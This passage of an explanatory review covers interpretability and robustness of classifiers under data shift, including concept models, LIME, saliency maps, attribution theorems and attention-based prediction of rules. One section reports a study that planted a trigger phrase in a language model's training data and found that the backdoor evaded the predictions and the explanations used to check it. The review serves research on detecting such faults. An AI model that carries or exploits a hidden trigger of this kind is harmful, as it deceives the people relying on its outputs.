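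Causal relationships can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point to evidence that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

### When causal knowledge helps

In the lung-disease example, suppose a virus reaches the new population, so that 60% of healthy people cough. The accuracy of the classifier that uses coughing falls from 90% to 59%, while the causal classifier, which uses only smoking, stays at 62%. The causal classifier is more accurate only if more than about 55% of healthy people cough, a very large increase from 10%. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also did best only after a strong shift.

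*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when causal knowledge helps a developer who has plenty of data from the old population and a few labelled cases from the new one. In its example, a developer wants to predict skin cancer in people with a different skin tone. The causes of the cancer work the same way in both groups. One symptom looks different in the new group, and another may or may not. The developer's causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidate sets of features, the causes alone or the causes plus the uncertain symptom.

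The developer trains a model for each candidate on the old data and uses the new cases to choose between them. For k candidates and n labelled cases from the new population, this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about

ln(k) / n

multiplied by a constant. Doubling the number of labelled cases halves the difference that the developer needs. If the difference is much smaller than this, no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Kostin and colleagues show that large changes in how features arise tend to create large differences between candidates, which is why causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

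A developer without causal knowledge needs a number of new cases proportional to d/ε to get within ε of the lowest possible error with d features. In favourable conditions, causal knowledge makes the number proportional to d instead. For an ε of 0.05, that is a twentieth as many cases, ignoring constants.

Kostin and colleagues prove the result for linear models that predict a number. The result also requires enough old data to train every candidate accurately, inputs in the new population that do not differ too much from the old ones, and at least one candidate that works well in the new population. If no candidate does, their procedure falls back on a model trained only on the new cases.

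This only partly answers Nastl and Hardt, whose models received no labelled cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues agree that ordinary training often beats causal methods in that situation. Developers usually cannot tell from the old data which features will keep their relation to the outcome, and those that do keep it may predict poorly.

Algorithms that automatically search for stable relationships face the same problem. Nastl and Hardt tried five on the eight tasks with enough training populations, and none improved on ordinary models trained on arguably causal features. Vuong, Vo and colleagues point out in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) that the theory behind such algorithms often assumes many varied training populations. With only a few, a developer cannot verify that a relationship is stable, and the algorithm may discard information that the classifier needs.

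Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods might do better at predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals, where the developer knows about a specific and drastic change: patients don't receive hospital treatment.

### Networks that use named concepts

Most evidence about tables does not apply directly to photographs, because the colour of a single pixel has no useful meaning. Some researchers have therefore tried to build interpretability into neural networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed networks of the form

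prediction = f(g(x))

The first part, g, scores an image for concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings". The second part, f, predicts the class from those scores alone. For birds, f multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A user can also correct a concept's score and see how the prediction changes.

Koh and colleagues tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. They trained f and g independently, sequentially (g first, then f on g's outputs), or jointly. To see how such models cope with a shortcut, researchers use altered photographs called TravelingBirds. *AIM* (2025) explains that each species has its own type of background in the training images, while the test images have random backgrounds. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives Koh and colleagues' results on these images, which appear here beside their results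 on the ordinary photographs:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Joint concept model | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Sequential concept model | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Independent concept model | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The concept models were less accurate on ordinary photographs but 13 to 15 points more accurate when the backgrounds changed, probably because many species share a concept. Birds with black wings appear on many backgrounds in the training images, so the background is a much weaker predictor of "black wings" than of the species.

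This is good evidence that a network built for interpretability can perform better under a particular shift. But the concept models were also trained on extra information, the concept labels that people had provided. A standard network that learned the same labels as a side task might have improved too, but the comparison does not include one. The concept models still got about half of the altered images wrong. They judged about 93% of concepts correctly, so they made about eight mistakes among the 112 concepts for each bird.

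### Hidden information in the concepts

A person can read f, but g is an ordinary neural network. In the joint and sequential models, f receives numerical scores from g instead of yes-or-no answers. Scores of 2.3 and 2.7 for "black wings" might both mean yes, while the difference helps f tell two species apart. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the class passes through a concept without being part of its meaning. If some of that information comes from the background, the model can depend on a shortcut that isn't in its list of concepts.

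The joint model had the highest ordinary accuracy of the three concept models. Koh and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to adjust the concepts to suit the task. That freedom also allows leakage, although the accuracy figures alone are not proof that it occurred.

The concept labels create a related problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that the usual version of the bird dataset gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, which Koh and colleagues chose by majority vote. A photograph can therefore be labelled "black wings" even if it does not show the bird's wings. A network could score well on the concepts by recognising the species, perhaps from the background, and giving that species' labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that high concept accuracy on a validation set does not rule out such shortcuts.

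Even an accurately named concept can be a shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examines models that distinguish water birds from land birds and can use concepts describing the background as well as the bird. Both kinds of concept model in the study relied on the background. Because the concepts had names, the researchers could identify the background concepts and retrain without them, which raised performance on the most difficult groups by 6 to 13 points.

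Deleting the background weights without retraining worked much less well. It improved performance on land birds over water, but in one case lowered performance on water birds over water by 53 points. The models had not been robust at first, but being able to read them made them easier to repair.

### Networks that use prototypes

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training images. A network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of a sparrow in the training data. The network adds up the similarities to reach its prediction, so the comparisons it displays as justification are part of the calculation. Rudin presents these networks as evidence that interpretable models can compete with black-box models at classifying images.

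The network measures similarity between its own internal representations, however, and these may not match what people see. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes in three trained bird classifiers with parts of cars. For each bird prototype, they chose the car part with the most similar internal representation, then trained the networks a little further. The networks still classified the birds with only a modest loss of accuracy in most cases:

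| Network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

In one case, the network's most important reason for classifying a bird as a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight. This reason is obviously strange. But when an ordinary prototype shows another bird's head, a reader may assume that the network compares the two heads as a person would. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

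The experiment weakens the claim that people can check prototype networks. If a car part can replace a bird part with little loss of performance, a reader can learn little from the prototype's picture about which property the network is using. Because the researchers chose the car parts deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary prototype networks use bad features, or how well they cope with new backgrounds.

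### Small disturbances

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested whether interpretable networks are robust to small changes in individual inputs, rather than to a new population. They studied networks that rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable one first estimates seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then calculates the emotion ratings from those. The researchers made small changes to the recordings, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible.

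The interpretable network's error rose much less than that of two black-box networks. One of the black boxes had the same structure but had not learned the musical qualities, so the structure alone did not explain the difference. The interpretable network was about as robust as networks trained with altered recordings. Its ratings of the original recordings were somewhat less accurate than those of the black boxes, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.67, compared with 0.73 and 0.70.

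Extra data may account for part of the interpretable network's advantage. All the networks learned emotions from the same 360 excerpts, but the interpretable one also learned the musical qualities from a set of 5,000. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

Studies of image classifiers have given conflicting results. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly because the studies tested different kinds of change. They compared a standard network with a concept model built on the same underlying network, using computer-generated images they could alter in controlled ways. On bird images, the concept model changed its prediction more often at every strength of alteration, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers switched five of the 15 concepts. On a dataset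 of ten everyday classes, both models almost always kept their predictions.

A changed prediction may be correct, since a bird with five altered attributes may really look like another species. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should treat interpretability and robustness as separate goals, because adding concepts can make a network less sensitive to some changes and more sensitive to others.

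## Do explanations of black-box models reveal faults that tests miss?

A developer who does not want to replace an accurate black-box model with an interpretable one can still use post-hoc explanations to look for shortcuts. Two well-known kinds are LIME, which lists the features that mattered most to a prediction, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most.

### How LIME fits a local model

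Ribeiro and colleagues give this procedure for LIME:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random. In an image, this means greying out patches. For each variant z, write down a list z′ of ones and zeros showing which parts remain.
3. Run the classifier on every variant to get f(z), the probability it assigns to the class in question.
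4. Give each variant a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select at most K parts and find the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the variants.
6. Show the user the weights in g.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "atheism" and "Christianity", and one message contains only the words "posting" and "faith". There are four possible variants:

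| Words left in the message | Classifier's probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "posting" and "faith" | 0.90 |
| "posting" only | 0.95 |
| "faith" only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

If all four count equally, the best linear model gives "posting" a weight of about +0.58 and "faith" a weight of about −0.18. A reader learns that the classifier depends mostly on a word that has nothing to do with religion. The linear model does not fit exactly, as it gives the full message a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.90.

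The choice of which parts of an input to remove limits what LIME can find. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". Removing patches of the photograph cannot reveal this, because the remaining patches are still sepia.

### How a saliency map is made

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe several kinds of saliency map. The simplest uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as each pixel changes:

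1. Run the network on the image and note its score for the class.
2. Calculate the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.05, its gradient is 5.
3. Drop the minus signs, so that only the size of each gradient counts.
4. Display the results as a picture, with the largest values brightest.

These maps are often noisy. A method called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image (50 in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments), each with random noise added.

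A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a score equals the brightness x of one pixel until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplying by the pixel's total change in brightness. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score.

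### Faults that explanations have exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier trained to separate atheist from Christian newsgroup posts. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

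The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these words by hand, then tested both on websites about the two subjects:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the held-out score would have chosen the classifier that did worse on websites. The researchers showed LIME explanations of both classifiers to paid online workers without machine-learning expertise, who were good at picking the better one. In another experiment, workers deleted words that looked irrelevant, without knowing that the website data existed. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, which took less than 11 minutes of work in total per classifier, the classifiers did much better on the websites.

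This is good evidence that explanations can reveal faults that an ordinary test misses. But this fault was easy to recognise, because anyone can see that "Posting" has no connection with atheism.

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

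They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs, but it had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions.

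| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Nearly half the students had already suspected the background because of two mistakes that the researchers chose to include. A developer reviewing real test results might not find such revealing mistakes.

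### Clever Hans

Researchers often call a classifier that succeeds by using a shortcut a "Clever Hans". According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that behaved like this. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on the test set. The researchers then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's output score and divides it among the pixels so that their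 shares add up to the total.

The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's heatmaps marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, and the held-out test could not expose the classifier's reliance on them because the test photographs had them too.

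The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" predictions but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the heatmap to find the tag, and they used these tests of the classifier's behaviour to show that the tag caused the predictions.

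The neural network also used a shortcut to identify aeroplanes. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue padding around aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person can check each group for unexpected patterns. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which again confirmed the shortcut.

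### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations work for a user who does not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in collections of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray in the class for children before puberty. Other shortcuts were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

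A network counted as faulty if adding a shortcut to images it had put in other classes switched more than 85% of its answers to the class associated with that shortcut. The normal networks used for comparison had to switch less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They tried three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution, in the form of four kinds of saliency map.
- Concept activation. The user collects images that share some concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them from other images. It then measures how much a move in that direction changes the score for a class.
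- Training-point ranking, which estimates which training images had the most influence on the network's error on a given image.

The saliency maps could reveal the hospital tag if the user examined an image that had one. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For hand X-rays, maps from the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

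The maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers put a tag on hand X-rays and ran them through a normal network, the maps still resembled the ideal tag map, with similarity scores between 0.46 and 0.61. A developer could easily have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the tag.

If the images had no tag, the user could not tell from the maps that the network depended on one. Three of the four methods did produce rather different maps for the faulty and normal networks on untagged hand X-rays, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer with only one network has no normal copy to compare it with. Concept activation had a similar weakness, because it tests only the concepts that the user thinks of. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not show that a network also used the tag.

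Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not" recommended for use) to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
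|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led participants to reject the faulty network. With a warning, only those who saw concept activation scores rejected it. Still, among participants without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. The normal network kept its rating of 4 with saliency maps and concept activation, so participants who saw these explanations seem to have noticed some difference between the networks.

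These results are compatible with the successes of LIME and heatmaps. The husky photographs had snow in them and the horse photographs had tags, so the explanations could point to the shortcut. Explanations are much less useful if the developer examines only images without the shortcut, or if the shortcut is hard to see.

### Can a program find what people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier to judge whether an explanation came from a network that depended on the shortcut, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks. If the explanations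 contained no useful information, this classifier would be right half the time.

The detector did better than that for every type of explanation tested. On one dataset, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, depending on the shortcut, and 80% to 89% with a method that identifies influential training examples. On the other, it was right about 99% to 100% of the time with saliency maps. It did almost as well when the image came from an unaffected class and did not contain the shortcut, although people could see nothing obviously wrong with those maps.

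This answers part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection, since the explanations did contain the information. But the detector was trained on 70 networks with the same shortcut as the ones it was tested on. To train it, a developer must already know which shortcut to plant, and could instead add that shortcut to some images and see whether the predictions change. The experiment does not show that a detector trained on one shortcut would recognise a different one, or that the method works on photographs or medical scans.

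### What an attribution cannot establish

The false alarms raise the question of what a feature's attribution reveals about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attributions from two popular methods may give no information about how the model responds to changes in a feature. The methods are Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

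Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose a model's score f(x) depends only on the brightness x of a hospital tag, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a black baseline, completeness requires the attribution for a white tag to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the scores at intermediate brightnesses.

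| Model's score, f(x) | Attribution for a white tag | What happens if the tag gets slightly darker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.5 | The score falls |
| 1.5x − x² | 0.5 | The score rises |
| x − x² | 0 | The score rises |

The first two models have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. The third has an attribution of zero, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it ignores the tag.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from an attribution whether a model has a certain fault, such as sensitivity to the tag. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of catching the fault, in the worst case over all the faulty models, and let specificity be its chance of clearing a sound model, again in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

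sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof generalises the example by taking any behaviour near the input and constructing a model that behaves that way there but varies elsewhere to produce any attribution the researchers choose.

The theorem applies to models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks, but not to linear models. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients. It is also a worst-case result, and explanations might be more reliable for the networks that developers actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but no method did so on images. However, the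 image experiments tested what the methods revealed about single pixels, and a method that fails this test might still pick out a large, visible tag.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then querying it directly. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and a developer wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. If it can, five random queries have at least a 92% chance of revealing it. If ten features can change together, the developer needs about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance, because the number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features. A computer can run that many, but the developer still has to choose which features to test.

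Correlated features cause another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states as a theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" here means roughly that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely mainly on a different one. Faithful rankings for the two models must put the features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must put them in the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked relative to each other.

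### Fidelity can fail when the data change

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation in principle. If an explanation matched a black box on every possible input, the developer could use the explanation instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs. Rudin also criticizes saliency maps for showing which part of an image matters but not what the network does with it.

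An explanation method that is sometimes wrong can still expose a fault, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. It is a much weaker basis for concluding that a model has no faults, particularly if it is wrong about the inputs the model will receive in use. Developers usually measure fidelity, which is how closely the explanations match the model's behavior, on data from the original population, so a high score, like high test accuracy, may not hold for other data.

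In the two-hospital example, one classifier follows the scanner mark. Suppose someone explains its output by saying that it follows the sign of disease. At hospital A, the mark and the sign agree for 86% of patients, so this false explanation correctly predicts the classifier's output for 86% of them. At hospital B, they agree for only 50%, so the explanation does no better than chance.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this effect in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained small transformers to choose the right closing bracket in long strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified part of each network with methods commonly used to make a network's internal activity easier to read, and checked how often the simplified and original networks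 agreed.

One simplification reduced the network's representation of each position to as few as four dimensions. On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have expected the network to fail on strings it handled correctly.

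Another simplification made the network use only the most relevant earlier position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. The simplified network closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who used it to judge the original would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

The researchers found a similar loss of fidelity in networks trained to complete Java code and then tested on other programming languages. The loss was largest for predictions that depend on one precise detail, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages. Java code with deeper nesting caused no noticeable loss, so not every change in the data reduces fidelity. The networks were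 small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

Simplification may fail in this way because it keeps whatever varies most in the network's activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of its internal activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. If the easy feature is enough for the original data but the hard one matters in the new data, the explanation will omit what the developer needs to know.

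A developer can partly guard against this by measuring fidelity on inputs from the new population. This doesn't require labels, because it compares the explanation with the model's own outputs. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled X-rays could check whether an explanation still describes its classifier, even if it could not yet measure the classifier's accuracy.

### A proposal to certify explanations

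In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that developers should certify a model's explanations as well as its predictions. Their main theorem concerns a feature v that is always 0 in the test population. Two models are identical except that one ignores v and the other gives it a large weight. They make the same predictions on every test case, so any score based on those predictions is the same for both. If v is sometimes 1 in use, the second model may fail. In the researchers' simulation, the first model was 82% accurate in use and the second was 41% accurate.

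The theorem is correct, but it mostly restates the familiar point that two models can score the same on a test and behave differently on other inputs. The paper concludes that detecting the bad model requires looking at its structure. That follows only if testers are limited to cases from the original population. A tester who tried a few inputs with v set to 1 could see the difference without looking inside either model.

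The paper's measure of "explanation fidelity" also differs from the usual one. It compares the features a model is sensitive to with those of a reference model the developer already trusts. A developer without a trustworthy reference model could not use it to tell whether a model is sound.

The experiments give the proposal mixed support. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which messages people would forward most on Telegram, a messaging service. They planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the heavily forwarded training messages. An attacker could then add the cue to other messages and get the classifier to label 88% of them as heavily forwarded, compared with 28% without the planted cue. Accuracy on validation data with the same cue rose from 73% to 89%, even though the classifier had become easier to manipulate.

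The explanation measure moved in the right direction, with the model's distance from the reference rising from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack became stronger. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers accept distances of up to 0.20 on the same collection of messages, so the classifier would have passed even under the strongest attack.

They also planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a language model that did the same task. The attack eventually succeeded almost every time. Neither the prediction scores nor the explanations revealed it, because the researchers had calculated both on messages without the trigger. A linear model has the same weights for every input, so a reader can find a suspicious weight without knowing the trigger. The language model's explanations depended on the inputs the researchers chose, as did Adebayo and colleagues' saliency maps.

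### People who use explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if the person reading it makes better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that had either two features or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

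The weights shown were the model's real weights, so poor fidelity could not have caused any mistakes. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to the US median, had the same result.

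The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartments were unusual. The disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared for this group.

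The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public judging individual predictions, while Caruana and colleagues' doctors looked for dangerous patterns in a whole model before anyone used it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether experts can audit a model in advance. They are evidence against relying on a model's everyday users to catch its mistakes just because they can see how it works. Expertise may not solve this problem, since Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of biased models.

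## Can a network's internal workings predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Researchers can test whether understanding a classifier tells a developer how it will behave after the data change. They can study a network on familiar data, predict what it will do on unfamiliar data, and then run it to check the prediction. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have seldom tried this, and usually predict what will happen when they alter part of a network instead.

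### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules could explain the labels in the training data:

- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: a string is valid if it has as many of each and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

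Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one and get a perfect score. The researchers held out the strings that satisfied only one rule.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Familiar |
| `()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Familiar |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | New |

The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

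All 270 models classified at least 99% of held-out familiar strings correctly, a deliberate case of underspecification. On 1,000 new strings, 66 models classified every string as valid, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 classified at least 90% of them as invalid, and only three models followed the nesting rule without exception.

Eighteen of the simplest models instead called a new string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Someone who had correctly worked out how these models classified familiar strings would therefore still have mispredicted how they classified new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

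### Attention patterns that predicted the rule

A transformer's attention heads combine information from different positions in the input. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

In the familiar string `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the third position onwards, which breaks the nesting rule. A head that gives weights of 0.1 to each of the first two brackets and 0.4 to each of the last two separates the positions that break the rule from those that do not. A head with the opposite weights separates them equally well. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

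They predicted that models with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head classified most of the new strings as invalid. About a third of the models that classified most of the new strings as invalid had no such head, so the method missed them. None of the 90 one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

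Li and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting which models would follow the nesting rule. They fitted each method on some models and tested it on others:

| Information used | AUC for randomly chosen models | AUC for models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

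The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large connection strengths. If the researchers had already tested other models with the same settings, they could predict a model's rule best from its settings, without looking inside it. For settings they had not tested, this method did little better than chance, but the attention patterns were still useful.

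The five general statistics included the largest attention weight and the weight on the end of the string. They did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although nobody chose them for a connection with nesting. Information from inside a network can therefore predict its behaviour without showing people, in a form they can read, what rule the network follows.

The hierarchical heads were also of limited practical use, because defining them required knowing that nesting was one of the possible rules. A developer who knew both rules could test the model on `())(` directly. The experiment shows that internal patterns can predict behaviour, but such a developer would not need them.

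### Patterns that worked against the rule

A pattern can predict a rule without helping the network carry it out. Li and colleagues checked for this using ablation, which means disabling or flattening part of a network. They made every attention head give equal weight to all the positions it could use, then tested the models again.

They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to the positions that break the nesting rule. A sign-matching head does this only if the last position breaks the rule, and otherwise gives more weight to the positions that don't break it.

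Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were about equally good signs that a model would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Ablating the violation-detecting heads made models less likely to follow the rule, while ablating the sign-matching heads made models more likely to follow it, so the sign-matching heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it.

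This result applies when researchers classify the heads by their behaviour on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make models with either type less likely to follow the nesting rule. So a developer with only familiar data would not have seen a clear case of a pattern working against the behaviour it predicts.

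Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but often had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). If disabling a component barely changes results on familiar data, the component may still matter a great deal on new data. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup components that can compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

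They repeated the work with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. The training examples did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

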